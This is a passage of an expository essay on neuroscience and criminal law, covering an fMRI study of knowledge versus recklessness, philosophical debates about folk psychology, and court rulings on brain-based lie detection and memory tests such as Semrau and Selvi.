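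The experiment is an even weaker answer to the Legal Realists, whose complaint was about courts. People may well differ in what they know while juries still choose the label according to how badly they want to punish. Jones and colleagues write that the Realist hypothesis is "not consistent with the data we collected", but nobody in the suitcase game judged anyone, and the researchers assigned the labels by counting suitcases.

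Research on how people judge others bears on this complaint, and some of it supports the Realists. Kuersten and Medaglia describe a study by Beattey and Fondacaro in which more than 60 per cent of participants wrongly found that a defendant had acted purposefully, a mistake that was more common when the harm was severe. Shen describes an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who cares only about profit and approves a programme with a side effect on the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82 per cent of participants said that he had brought it about intentionally, but when it was beneficial, 77 per cent said that he had not.

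### Which differences deserve more punishment

Even a well-established brain difference would not show that one group deserves more punishment than the other. Jones and colleagues also used their classifier to predict how many suitcases a reckless participant was looking at. If it could distinguish a one-in-three risk from a one-in-five risk, nobody would conclude that the Code needs a separate category for each. They also used it to predict how many tunnels had guards. People's brains presumably respond to the chance of being caught, but that chance is irrelevant to mens rea. Legislators have to decide which differences matter before a scan can be useful to them.

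The distinction between knowledge and recklessness also looks like a matter of degree. Shen and colleagues point out that a person either wants a result or does not, which separates purpose from knowledge. A person is also either aware of a risk or unaware of it, which separates recklessness from negligence. Knowledge and recklessness both involve awareness and differ only in how probable the person thinks the harm is. Jones and colleagues accept much of this, describing knowledge as a judgement that harm is 100 per cent likely and lower probabilities as lessening degrees of recklessness. The classifier's weak result for one suitcase against two fits this picture, but the Code's definitions are better evidence because a result from only 20 people may be noise.

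Because the Code sometimes treats awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, the boundary between the two states presumably lies somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent. The suitcase game had no condition in that range, so it compared cases on either side of the boundary but did not test the boundary itself. Jones and colleagues suggest studying high-probability cases in future work.

A continuum would make Colorado's sentences harder to defend. Suppose one defendant thought the chance that someone would die was 85 per cent, and another thought it was 95 per cent. If the jury draws the line at 90 per cent, the first could get probation and the second at least 16 years. This is a good argument for narrowing the gap between the sentences, but a weaker one for abolishing the categories, since the difference between a near-certainty and a small risk would still be large.

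### What the authors claim and disclaim

Jones and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They write that no experiment can decide whether the law should keep its four categories, and that legislators could have kept the distinction even if the study had found no brain difference. Their finding supports the distinction only to the extent that good policy requires the categories to reflect brain differences. They also say that the finding bears on general policy and not on the guilt of individual defendants, because the scanner detects only states present during the scan. They object to a *Daily Mail* headline claiming that AI could tell whether a person was guilty of a crime. Vilares and colleagues were more cautious still, calling the work only a proof of concept.

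Jones and colleagues qualify their claim enough that nobody can fairly accuse them of deriving a law directly from a scan. But in the same essay they also say that the moral legitimacy of the Code's categories depends on whether they correspond to different brain states, and that the results are the first empirical support for separate punishments. The qualified claim is too weak to justify either statement. They never show why good policy should require evidence of a brain difference once there is evidence of a psychological one.

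The premise that unequal punishment needs a real psychological difference still holds, as does the assumption that such a difference has some counterpart in the brain. But the experiment measured a difference in only one group of 20 people, and the cause of that difference is uncertain. The law therefore gains much less support than the essay suggests. The essay's advice that jurors need clearer instructions is sound, but the evidence for it comes from the juror studies.

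### Keeping the distinction for some crimes

Jones and colleagues base the essay's most unusual proposal on the difference between the two groups. They suggest that knowledge and recklessness may be most distinct when people learn the risk of being caught before they learn the crucial fact. They infer that the distinction may mean less for someone who does not realise that her conduct is illegal, since she does not see herself as at risk. Legislators might therefore keep the distinction for some crimes or circumstances and drop it for others. Jones and colleagues stress that they are only raising the possibility.

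The experiment gives little reason to adopt it. Jones and colleagues have suggested that the contraband-first group had a brain difference that fMRI missed. If so, the classifier's failure in that group is not evidence that the distinction was weaker there. The crime also doesn't depend on the order in which people learn the facts. One courier may see the guards before she realises what is in her suitcase and another afterwards, but both can commit the same offence.

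Inferring ignorance of the law from the order in which participants saw the information is even less justified. Both groups had seen the guards by the time they decided, and the researchers told none of the participants that the contents were illegal. A courier can also be certain that a drug is in her suitcase while wrongly believing that it is legal.

Shen and colleagues had raised a more plausible version of the idea in 2011, six years before the brain-scan results appeared. They suggested that U.S. states might merge knowledge and recklessness for homicide alone, where the choice between them can have dramatic consequences. They listed clearer jury instructions and new definitions as alternatives. The case for any of these reforms depends on how well jurors can apply the categories and how much punishment each category deserves.

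## Can ordinary mental concepts be found in brain data?

Most objections to the suitcase experiment concern whether the classifier detected the right difference. Some lawyers and philosophers have a more basic doubt about whether "knowing" and "intending" correspond to anything a scanner could detect. These are terms of folk psychology, which people learned to apply by watching and talking to each other long before anyone had measured a brain.

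### People who act for reasons

The law professor Stephen Morse argued in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology* (2008) that criminal law cannot do without folk psychology. A legal rule influences people by giving them a reason to act or hold back. The courier learns that carrying drugs across a border is a crime, considers this along with what she wants and believes, and decides whether to make the trip. If people could not use rules this way, the law could not affect what they do. Lawmakers therefore have to assume that most adults can understand rules and act for reasons, though not that they always reason well.

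In *Avoiding Irrational NeuroLaw Exuberance* (2011), Morse argued that brain evidence has to be translated into legal terms, because the legal criteria for guilt are acts and mental states, whereas neuroscientists describe mechanisms. Suppose an expert testifies that the courier's insula was unusually active at the border. By itself, that is only a fact about blood flow. The expert would have to explain how it bears on whether she knew about the drugs, for example by showing how often such activity accompanies knowledge and how often it accompanies worry about missing a connection. The court also needs an independent account of what counts as knowing, because the scan cannot provide one.

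Morse's slogan is that "actions speak louder than images". If a test result conflicts with how a person actually behaves, he would trust the behaviour, because the legal criteria concern behaviour. He compares this with back pain. A man may have a dreadful-looking spine, but if he regularly exercises on a trampoline without difficulty, back pain has not disabled him. If doctors suspect that he is faking and his behaviour does not settle the matter, a completely normal spine might help them decide. Brain data could help in the same way when behaviour is unclear, but only if the image correlates very strongly with the behaviour.

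### Morse's part in the suitcase study

In the same article, Morse doubted that neuroscience would be able to identify particular kinds of mens rea in the foreseeable future. Six years later, he helped design and write up the suitcase study as one of its ten authors. Vilares and colleagues write in the study's summary that brain imaging can determine "with high accuracy" which side of a legal boundary a person's mental state is on.

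Morse's general position is consistent with the study. Vilares and colleagues call it "absurd" to suggest that assessing a defendant's mental state could be reduced, even in principle, to classifying brain data. They add that a verdict is legitimate partly because jurors judge the defendant themselves rather than defer to a machine. Morse had also hoped that brain studies would help refine the folk categories, and that work on the categories would suggest new studies. The suitcase experiment fits this description, since the team took the Code's definitions as given and looked for a brain difference to match them.

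His forecast is harder to reconcile with the study's bolder claims. He had also warned against relying on small samples, unreplicated results and behaviour inside a scanner, and all three warnings apply to a result from 20 people playing a game. The most likely explanation is that he regards the study as a first step that has little bearing on real defendants, as its caveats suggest. The study also has ten authors, so some sentences may not reflect his view. He did not co-write the 2020 essay, which makes the larger legal claims.

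His co-author Read Montague, whose laboratory ran the experiment, has much less respect for the folk picture. In Medical Xpress' *Researchers predict crime knowledge states in the human brain* (2017), he says that lawyers see people as conscious and deliberate, although 99 per cent of the nervous system's decisions never reach consciousness. It is hard to see how anyone could count these decisions, and many of them presumably concern things like balance and eye movements. The law requires only that the few conscious decisions affect what people do. The experiment also depended on conscious decisions, since participants had to understand the instructions, notice the number of suitcases and choose with the payoffs in mind.

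### Behaviour as part of what the words mean

In *Minds, Brains, and Law* (2013), Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson go further than Morse. They distinguish inductive evidence from criterial evidence. A wet pavement is inductive evidence of rain, because experience shows that the two go together. Criterial evidence is connected to a claim by the meaning of the words. For example, being able to make legal chess moves, answer questions about the rules and correct other players' mistakes is a large part of what it means to know the rules. Pardo and Patterson hold that behaviour and ability are criterial evidence of knowing and intending, while brain activity is at best inductive evidence.

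One way to test this is to imagine a case where brain data and behaviour conflict. Suppose every volunteer who knew what was in a suitcase had shown a certain brain pattern. The courier shows the pattern too, but she opens her case at customs without hesitation, is astonished by the packets and calls the police herself. Years later, with nothing left to gain from pretending, she still cannot say who put them there or what they contained. We would conclude that the pattern was less reliable than it had seemed, not that she had known all along. If instead she lacked the pattern but had weighed the packets and texted the buyer the quantity, we would say that she knew. A single show of surprise can be an act, so the criterion has to be all of her behaviour, including what she would do if she had no reason to pretend.

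The suitcase team's account of their method supports Pardo and Patterson. Vilares and colleagues write that their ability to classify people from brain data was "parasitic" on the common-sense interpretation of behaviour they used to label their training data. Jones and colleagues add that, "absent inconsistent behavior to the contrary", they can reasonably believe that someone who carries a single suitcase knows what is in it. By that standard, a participant who kept acting as if a single suitcase might be empty would not have counted as knowing, regardless of her scan.

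Jones and colleagues also explain knowledge and recklessness without mentioning brains. A man emails his neighbour to ask if he can borrow her car. She has refused about half the time in the past. In one version he reads her refusal and takes the car anyway, which is a knowing theft. In the other he takes it without checking for a reply, which is a reckless one. A lawyer could distinguish the two using only these facts.

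Morse lists an earlier article by Pardo and Patterson among works that treat any inference from brains to mental states as a category error. The argument in their book does not require so strong a claim, because a good correlation is still evidence, and may sometimes be the only evidence. For example, doctors might ask a patient who is awake but cannot move or speak to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking around her house for "no", which a scanner can distinguish. If she correctly answers dozens of questions about her family, it would be unreasonable to deny that she knows the answers. Pardo and Patterson could reply that she is exercising an ability, and that the doctors first had to test the method on people who could confirm what they were imagining. That seems right, but the example also shows that brain data can reveal things an observer could not already see.

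### The thermometer reply

An instrument can become more reliable than the judgements first used to check it. People once judged warmth by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings rose when things felt warmer. Now people trust the thermometer when it and touch disagree. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermometer gives one temperature. Similarly, researchers might train a brain classifier on people whose mental state is obvious, then use it to correct jurors about people whose mental state is not.

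This is a good reply to the claim that common-sense labels make a classifier worthless. But people came to trust thermometers over touch for reasons that do not yet apply to brain classifiers. Melting ice gave the same reading every day, which provided a fixed point that did not depend on anyone's skin. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave roughly the same readings. The readings also fitted into laws about heat and gases, which predicted things that nobody could feel. The suitcase classifier worked only for participants who had seen the guards first, and people would not have trusted a thermometer over touch if it had a similar restriction.

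Davis (2018), in *Efficient causation and neuroscientific explanations of criminal acts*, points out that the brain has a good deal of redundancy, so a person may keep an ability after a stroke as the brain reorganises. He concludes that no one can identify a single causal chain in the brain that leads to a given outcome. If people can arrive at the same belief through different brain processes, a classifier trained on some people's brain data may fail on other people's.

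Another obstacle is what Morse calls the "clear cut" problem. Researchers usually start with clear cases because they need to know who belongs in which group. A marker found this way may distinguish the clear cases but be little help with ambiguous ones, where a court would want it. For example, studies have found small average brain differences between people who clearly have schizophrenia and people who do not, but the groups overlap too much for a scan to settle the diagnosis of someone whose behaviour is ambiguous.

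An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a brain marker averages 60 in people who clearly know something and 40 in people who clearly only suspect it. In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A cut-off at 50 then misclassifies about 2 per cent of people. If the averages in ambiguous cases were 52 and 48, with the same spread, the same cut-off would misclassify about 34 per cent. Researchers who had tested only clear cases would report an error rate of about 2 per cent, but the rate in court would be closer to 34 per cent.

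Nobody can measure the error rate for real ambiguous cases, because there are no agreed labels to check against. In a laboratory, researchers could create labels by privately telling some volunteers what a suitcase contains and giving others only grounds for suspicion. They could pay all the volunteers to behave so that observers cannot tell who knows, then check whether the classifier is more accurate than the observers. This would be a fair test of the thermometer reply. The labels would still depend on the common-sense assumption that people know what they have just clearly been told, but few critics would dispute that.

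### Knowledge in sleep and intentions out of mind

A sleeping woman still knows her address, because she could give it if someone woke her. Philosophers call such knowledge dispositional, meaning that it consists in what a person is able or ready to do, whether or not she is doing it now. Similarly, a courier who packs drugs in her case, boards a night train and falls asleep before the border still knows that she is carrying them. It would be strange for the law to acquit her because she was asleep. The Code's word for knowledge is "aware", which can suggest a conscious thought, but a court could hardly require her to think about the drugs for the whole journey.

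The suitcase classifier would be of no use with the sleeping courier. It was trained on brain data from the few seconds after the suitcases appeared, when participants were finding out what they might carry. A person can know something for decades after finding it out, and a classifier trained on the moment of discovery might not detect that lasting knowledge at all. A negative result would therefore not show that she was ignorant.

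Her brain presumably still stores the knowledge in some form, since she would give the right answer on waking and a stranger would not. If a future instrument could detect that stored trace, the time limits of fMRI would matter less, because the trace would still be there after her arrest. Morse similarly argues that the capacity for rationality and control may be stable enough for a later scan to provide some evidence of what it was at the time of the crime. But a scan a month later showing that the courier knows about the drugs would not establish that she knew during the crime, because any defendant who had heard the charges would also know.

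People can also keep an intention while not thinking about it. Suppose a man decides on 1 March to burn down his warehouse on 1 April for the insurance. For days at a time he goes to work, plays with his children and does not think about the fire, but he still intends to set it. He turns down an invitation for the evening of 1 April, moves his favourite tools out of the building and renews his policy. If someone he trusted asked about his plans, he would tell them. A brain scan on 15 March might find nothing relevant, while a scan of a crime novelist who has no intention of starting a fire might show that she is vividly imagining a burning warehouse.

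Most experiments on intention in the brain cover a much shorter period. In a famous 1983 study that Davis describes, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to press a key whenever they chose and to report when they had felt the will to move. Brain activity began to shift up to half a second before the press, and before the moment people reported. Researchers later detected activity related to a choice up to ten seconds before it. These findings are about an urge to move a finger for no particular reason. The arsonist's intention lasts a month, has a reason and shows in what he does about invitations and tools. To label his scans correctly, researchers would have to follow his behaviour over the same month.

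### The surgeon and the joyrider

A surgeon offers to operate on a woman who will almost certainly die within weeks without surgery. The surgeon thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the operation will kill her, and she agrees to it. Another man drives a stolen car at high speed through a shopping street for the thrill of it, and he also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will die. Only the driver is reckless, but an instrument that measured awareness of risk perfectly would give the same reading for him and the surgeon.

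A better scanner might also detect what each of them wants, distinguishing the surgeon's hope of saving her patient from the joyrider's desire for excitement. Someone would still have to decide whether excitement justifies a one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian. Finding out whether each of them believes the risk is justified wouldn't help either. The joyrider may sincerely believe that the thrill is worth the risk, and on the usual reading of the Code he would be no less reckless.

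Jurors decide whether a risk was unjustifiable, and whether disregarding it was a gross deviation, by weighing the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about. Their answers depend on social standards, which change over time. One generation may tolerate a way of driving that the next considers reckless, even if the drivers' brains are no different. A brain scan therefore cannot answer these questions, however accurate it becomes.

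Vilares and colleagues accept that some cases of uncertainty are not cases of recklessness. Activity in the brain area they link to moral decisions might show that a person was making a moral judgement, but not whether the judgement was right. Morse makes a similar point about responsibility in general. Scientific evidence can help us decide how much capacity for rationality a person needs before the state may punish her, but it can't settle the question, which is moral, political and ultimately legal.

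Knowledge involves much less judgement of this kind. Someone has to decide what counts as a "high probability", but the remaining question is mainly what the courier thought. Brain data are therefore more useful for assessing knowledge, and the awareness of risk that is one part of recklessness, than for assessing recklessness as a whole.

### The case against the folk picture

Everything so far has assumed that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, is roughly true. Eliminativists think it may not be. They see "belief" and "desire" as terms in an old theory that a better one may replace, just as chemists dropped the idea of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology had hardly improved since ancient Greece and could not explain sleep, memory or mental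 illness. If he is right, there may be no brain state that is knowledge.

A less drastic view is that mental states exist but do not cause behaviour. Humbach (2019), in *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy*, argues that physical processes in the brain and body explain behaviour without intentions or reasons. People believe that intentions cause actions because intentions regularly come first, and he regards this inference as a well-known fallacy. The hands of a watch move as the sun crosses the sky, but neither causes the other. If culpable mental states do not cause crimes, he argues, the usual reason for saying that offenders deserve punishment no longer holds. Society would still have to restrain dangerous people, but as a regrettable necessity.

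Libet's result is weak support for such a view, though some scientists and philosophers cite it because the brain activity came before the feeling of deciding. The feeling of deciding to move a finger is a small part of what people mean by acting for a reason, and Libet's volunteers had already decided, for their own reasons, to take part and follow his instructions.

The main difficulty with Humbach's argument is that brain causes exclude mental causes only if the two are separate things. Davis observes that a computer processor is a lattice of gates, but that its true nature appears only when it runs a program. An engineer can trace a payroll error to voltages in the gates or to a bug in the program, and both explanations can be correct. The courier's knowledge might relate to her neurons in the same way that the program relates to the gates. Humbach makes the opposite point by comparing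 talk of intentions to describing a laptop's memory by the pictures on its screen, which is convenient but does not identify the cause. They disagree largely about whether mental states are more like the program or the pictures, and a correlation between brain activity and mental states is compatible with either view.

In *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen instead target the popular belief in free will. They accept that neuroscience changes nothing in legal doctrine, because the law as written requires only that people be minimally rational, whether or not free will exists. But they think that most people want offenders to suffer because they believe in a kind of free will that science rules out. They expect this belief to fade as neuroscience shows more vividly how brains produce choices, and expect support for punishing people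 because they deserve it to fade too.

Morse answers that current science does not come close to showing that people's mental states have no effect on their behaviour, so those who want to overturn the folk picture have to prove their case. He also argues that the radical view gives no guidance, because if reasons do not matter, there is no reason to adopt any particular law. This argument has some force against a person who rejects reasons altogether, but little against Greene and Cohen, who would keep punishment for practical purposes, as Morse notes, and use it only where it does some good. They would probably have to keep something like mens rea as well, since Wechsler's point about deterrence would still apply.

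### What each side would accept as evidence

The laboratory test with volunteers who conceal what they know would interest Morse most. A classifier that beat human observers in that test, and again in other laboratories and with other tasks, would answer much of his complaint about clear cases. An expert would still have to connect the result to the legal definition. Morse would want conclusive proof that mental states do not affect what people do before giving up the folk picture altogether.

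Pardo and Patterson could accept the same success as good inductive evidence of knowledge. No experiment could persuade them that knowledge is itself a brain pattern, because their claim is about what the word means. This makes their position suspiciously hard to refute, but the meaning of a word can change. If people came to trust a scanner over behaviour, as they now trust a thermometer over touch, "knowing" might mean something closer to what the scanner measures. Pardo and Patterson could then fairly ask whether the new concept was still the one that justified the punishment.

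For an eliminativist, much depends on how the brain stores information. It would be strong evidence for folk psychology if researchers found separate stored states that matched particular beliefs, and if altering one changed a person's behaviour as the everyday explanation predicts. A long and thorough search that found no such states would be evidence against it. The suitcase result hardly bears on the question, because seeing one suitcase and seeing five should produce different brain activity on any theory.

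Humbach understands causation as a physical process involving things like a flow of energy, so he would want to see how a mental state moves a body, not just that thoughts and actions are regularly connected. Anyone who thinks that mental states are brain processes under another description will reply that neuroscientists are already studying how they do this. Greene and Cohen's forecast is easier to check. Surveys can show whether people who learn more about the brain become less supportive of retribution, but not whether the change is justified.

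## Brain evidence of a person's thoughts in court

Suppose the courier's lawyer sends her for a brain scan and wants the jury to hear the result. The judge must first decide whether the result is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it at all. If it is, the jurors decide how much weight it deserves. Courts already see many brain scans, but mostly for other purposes. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) reports that images of brain structure now feature in almost every American death-penalty case. They may help show that a defendant's brain is damaged or immature. Scans offered as evidence of what someone was thinking have had much less success.

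### What an expert has to show

The oldest American test for scientific evidence comes from a case about lie detection. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to use changes in his blood pressure to show that he was telling the truth. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit this evidence because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its scientific field. New York and several other states still use this test. It spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it can keep out a sound method because it is new.

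Federal courts have followed a different approach since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's methods themselves. As Judge Stranch explained in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), four factors usually matter: whether the technique can be tested or has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A judge can admit evidence even without general acceptance.

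Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on enough facts or data and on reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Some judges had been leaving these questions to the jury. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the side offering the expert to persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each condition. The amendment also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method, which makes it easier to stop an expert from testifying that the courier "did not know" when the method supports only a statement about probabilities.

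Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even evidence that passes these tests if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by a danger such as misleading the jury, confusing the issues or causing unfair prejudice.

### The suitcase classifier before a judge

The knowing–reckless classifier would fail the *Frye* test. Its developers call it a proof of concept, and no laboratory is known to have replicated it. The judge would ask whether neuroscientists generally accept fMRI for distinguishing knowledge from recklessness, even if the courier's lawyer pointed out that they generally accept fMRI itself.

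Under *Daubert*, the classifier does better on two factors. Other laboratories can test it by repeating the suitcase game, and the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Its error rate is a serious problem, because it ranged from about 20 to 68 per cent depending on the number of suitcases and the order of the pictures. The judge could not tell which figure in that range applies to a woman at a real checkpoint, and none of the data come from a real crime. There are also no agreed standards for how many trials to run or what score should count as knowing.

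Rule 702 creates further difficulties. Data from 20 people give little support for an opinion about anyone else, and the expert could not apply the method to the facts of the case because nobody scanned the courier as she crossed the border. If she played the suitcase game in a scanner now, the scan would only show how she responds to the game.

A judge who found some small value in the result would still have to weigh it under Rule 403 against the risk that jurors, after days of argument about voxels and cross-validation, would remember only that a brain scan had shown the defendant did not know. Exclusion would be right under any of these rules.

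### Lorne Semrau's three scans

The *Semrau* case is the closest a federal appeals court has come to this question, because the dispute was about mens rea. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. His staff billed public health insurance for a more expensive type of visit than the psychiatrists had recorded. Prosecutors had to prove that he acted knowingly and with intent to defraud. He said the billing codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from an insurer's helpline.

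Semrau's lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection. Laken tested Semrau for free but acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts accepted the method, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010). Semrau lay in the scanner and answered questions such as whether he had used the expensive code to cheat Medicare. Instructions on a screen showed him when to lie and when to tell the truth. Neutral questions, such as whether he liked to swim, provided a baseline.

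Laken scanned Semrau once with questions about the billing codes and once with questions about charges for tests of involuntary movement. He reported that Semrau was "not deceptive" in the first scan and "deceptive" in the second. Semrau had complained of fatigue, so Laken shortened the questions on the movement tests, scanned him again two weeks later, and reported that he was "not deceptive".

Stranch and two other judges on the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, upheld the trial court's decision to exclude the results. The method satisfied the testing and peer-review factors, at least in the laboratory. Laken's volunteers had typically pretended to steal a ring or a watch, and received a modest payment if their lie went undetected. He reported accuracy of 86 to 97 per cent in these studies, but only 71 per cent in one involving mock sabotage. None of the research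 tested someone who had given the same account for years and faced prison if nobody believed him. The volunteers were also all 50 or younger, while Semrau was 63.

Laken's account of his error rates shows how easily an expert can mislead a court about such a test. He wrote that a "deceptive" result in someone claiming to be truthful was accurate only 6 per cent of the time. The underlying study had instead found that the test correctly identified 6 per cent of truthful people. Suppose 100 liars and 100 truthful people take the test, and it labels all the liars and 94 of the truthful people deceptive. Of the 194 people with that label, 100 are liars, so the label is accurate about 52 per cent of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that Laken's claim was mathematically wrong. *More on Semrau* (2012), a legal blog post, calls it encouraging that the judges recognised the need for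 two separate numbers to describe a test's errors.

The third scan troubled the judges because an examiner can use a high false-alarm rate as an excuse to repeat the test until the client passes. If a test catches a liar 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a liar who takes it three times has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least once.

The judges also upheld the exclusion under Rule 403. The defence had arranged the test without telling the prosecutors, who therefore could not suggest questions, and nobody would have heard about it if Semrau had failed. Laken could say only that Semrau was truthful overall, and conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions. Stranch observed that this finding was consistent even with the verdict, in which the jury convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on nearly all the others.

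The jury learned much more about his intent from ordinary evidence. In July 2003, Medicare cut its Mississippi payment from $37 to $23 for the code his psychiatrists were recording. Twenty days later, his company started billing under a code that paid $45. He told staff to use the higher-paying code regardless of what the psychiatrists had written. The practice ended four days after he received a grand jury subpoena.

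State judges applying *Frye* reached the same result. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), a New York judge refused to let Laken testify about the credibility of a key witness because credibility was a matter for the jury. In 2012 a Maryland judge excluded fMRI lie detection from Gary Smith's murder trial, finding that it had "not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community" (quoted in MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, *fMRI and Lie Detection*).

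### Tests for memory instead of lies

Some researchers try to detect whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime, which does not require the suspect to say anything. They usually use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The suspect sees a series of words or pictures. Most are irrelevant, but a few, called probes, show details that only investigators and someone involved in the crime should know. For example, the real murder weapon might appear among several other weapons. A rare item that means something to a person tends to produce a rise in voltage, known as the P300, about 300 milliseconds or more after it appears. Examiners also include items that everyone taking the test knows, to check that recognition produces the response (Murphy and Rissman, 2020, *Evidence of memory from brain data*).

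Lawrence Farwell developed a version called brain fingerprinting and used it on Terry Harrington, whom an Iowa jury had convicted of murder in 1978. More than 20 years after the conviction, Farwell reported that Harrington's brain responses showed recognition of details of his alibi but not of the crime. Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2012), in *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, write that the method was "ruled admissible" in this case. A lower-court judge heard the evidence but refused Harrington a new trial. The Iowa Supreme Court ordered one in *Harrington v. State* (2003) because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect. It did not consider the brain test, so Harrington's success is not evidence for or against the test.

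Farwell and colleagues report no errors in 76 field tests. Even if every result was correct, a method with a true error rate of almost 4 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 76 right. Farwell also has a commercial interest in the method. His article cites a rival group whose techniques missed 35 per cent of people who had the relevant information, and 67 per cent when people used tricks to beat the test. He attributes the difference to the rivals' departures from his procedures. Independent laboratories would have to test both methods under the same conditions to establish whether he is right.

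A missing response is also hard to interpret. Murphy and Rissman point out that a person may have forgotten a detail or never noticed it. A guilty man who never looked closely at the weapon could appear innocent. A strong response does not establish guilt either, because a witness or someone who heard an officer mention the weapon might also recognise it.

An Indian court took more risk with this kind of evidence in 2008, when it convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, Udit Bharati. According to Murphy and Rissman, she sat in silence, wearing a cap of electrodes, and listened to statements such as "I got arsenic from the shop". Software classified her responses as showing "experiential knowledge", meaning that she had done these things and not just heard about them. The court relied partly on this result, and the same laboratory provided evidence in two more murder convictions within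 six months. The statements came from the investigators' theory of the crime. Suspects usually hear such a theory during questioning, so the evidence was worth very little unless the software could tell whether she remembered committing the crime or only being accused of it.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India ruled that investigators may not force anyone to take a brain-based test, a polygraph or a "truth serum" interview. It based the ruling on the constitutional rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. Even when a suspect consents, the prosecution cannot use the result itself as evidence, though it may use something police find because of the test, such as a weapon. The judges also doubted the science, but their main ruling would apply even to a perfectly accurate test.

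India's Supreme Court applied *Selvi* again in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), overturning a lower court's acceptance of a police plan to interview all the accused in a case under truth serum. Some researchers are still interested in scanning suspects. Opancina, Sebek and Janjic (*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, 2024) propose combining fMRI with interrogation in urgent cases such as an imminent terrorist attack. They also write that no method of detecting withheld information has yet proved reliable. A false result would be particularly dangerous in such an emergency because police could waste hours on the wrong suspect.

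### Between the laboratory and the defendant

The scan normally comes long after the crime. Semrau's disputed billing ended in December 2004, and Laken scanned him five years later. Laken acknowledged that his test detects only whether someone believes what he is saying at the time of the scan. A man who committed fraud may have persuaded himself by then that he was confused.

Memory tests avoid part of this problem because a memory can outlast the event. Murphy and Rissman give the example of a defendant who says he believed his gun was unloaded. A reliable test showing that he had seen bullets in the chamber would count against him. But the test would detect only his memory of the bullets, so the jury would still have to infer what he believed when he fired. According to Murphy and Rissman, nobody has attempted to detect a past mental state directly, and it is not clear how anyone could.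 They call this the "time travel" problem and doubt that better technology will solve it.

Studies also report results for groups, whereas a jury has to decide about one person. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, note that applying a group finding to an individual takes further information and inference. For example, an average accuracy of 71 per cent could come from a method that is right 92 per cent of the time for half the population and 50 per cent for the other half. If nobody can tell which half the defendant belongs to, the average may be the best available estimate for him, even though the test might reveal little about him. Age, medication, brain injury or stress might also put him outside the range of people the researchers studied.

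Examiners can reduce this problem by testing the method on the defendant himself. They might ask him to lie and tell the truth about things they can check, such as his date of birth, and see how well the classifier separates the lies from the true answers. This would show whether it works for harmless lies told on instruction, but it might still fail for a lie he has repeated for years to stay out of prison.

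Volunteers usually do as they are told, but a defendant may not, and moving his head can be enough to spoil a scan. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen cite a study by Ganis and colleagues in which trained participants fooled an fMRI test with simple countermeasures. Even a cooperative subject may respond differently once something is at stake. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* describes an experiment in which people committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner. In two parts of the brain, activity rose during lies when participants believed a lie detector was on, but not when they thought it was off. A classifier trained on people who expect no consequences might therefore miss lies by people who do, or the other way round.

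A court could order a suspect into a scanner, but it could not easily make him pay attention to the questions. The law may also forbid compelled brain-reading. Ligthart and colleagues argue that the European right to private life can protect people against it, though they think some kinds could be lawful. The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on the question when they wrote.

The remaining gap comes from reverse inference, which is reasoning from brain activity back to the mental process that supposedly caused it. Several studies have found that certain frontal and parietal areas are more active when people lie, perhaps because lying takes more effort than telling the truth. But activity in those areas does not establish that someone is lying. Semrau had to read long questions about billing codes while tired, which an honest man might also find effortful. Suppose a pattern appears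 in 90 per cent of lies and 60 per cent of difficult but truthful answers. Seeing the pattern would multiply the odds that an answer is a lie rather than a difficult truth by only 1.5.

### Deception or selfishness

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested whether a classifier trained on lies had learned to detect lying itself. They scanned 33 people playing a game with another player. On each trial, the participant saw two options for dividing some money. The first might give her $10 and the other player $7, and the second might reverse the amounts. The other player chose between them without seeing the amounts, so he depended on her message. In the deception task, she had to tell him which option would earn him more, and could lie to get the larger share.

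The control task had the same players and payoffs, but her message said only which option she preferred. She could still ask for the larger share, which was selfish but not deceptive. Participants recommended the option that favoured themselves on 61.9 per cent of control trials and 54.6 per cent of deception trials, so some were presumably willing to be selfish but not to lie.

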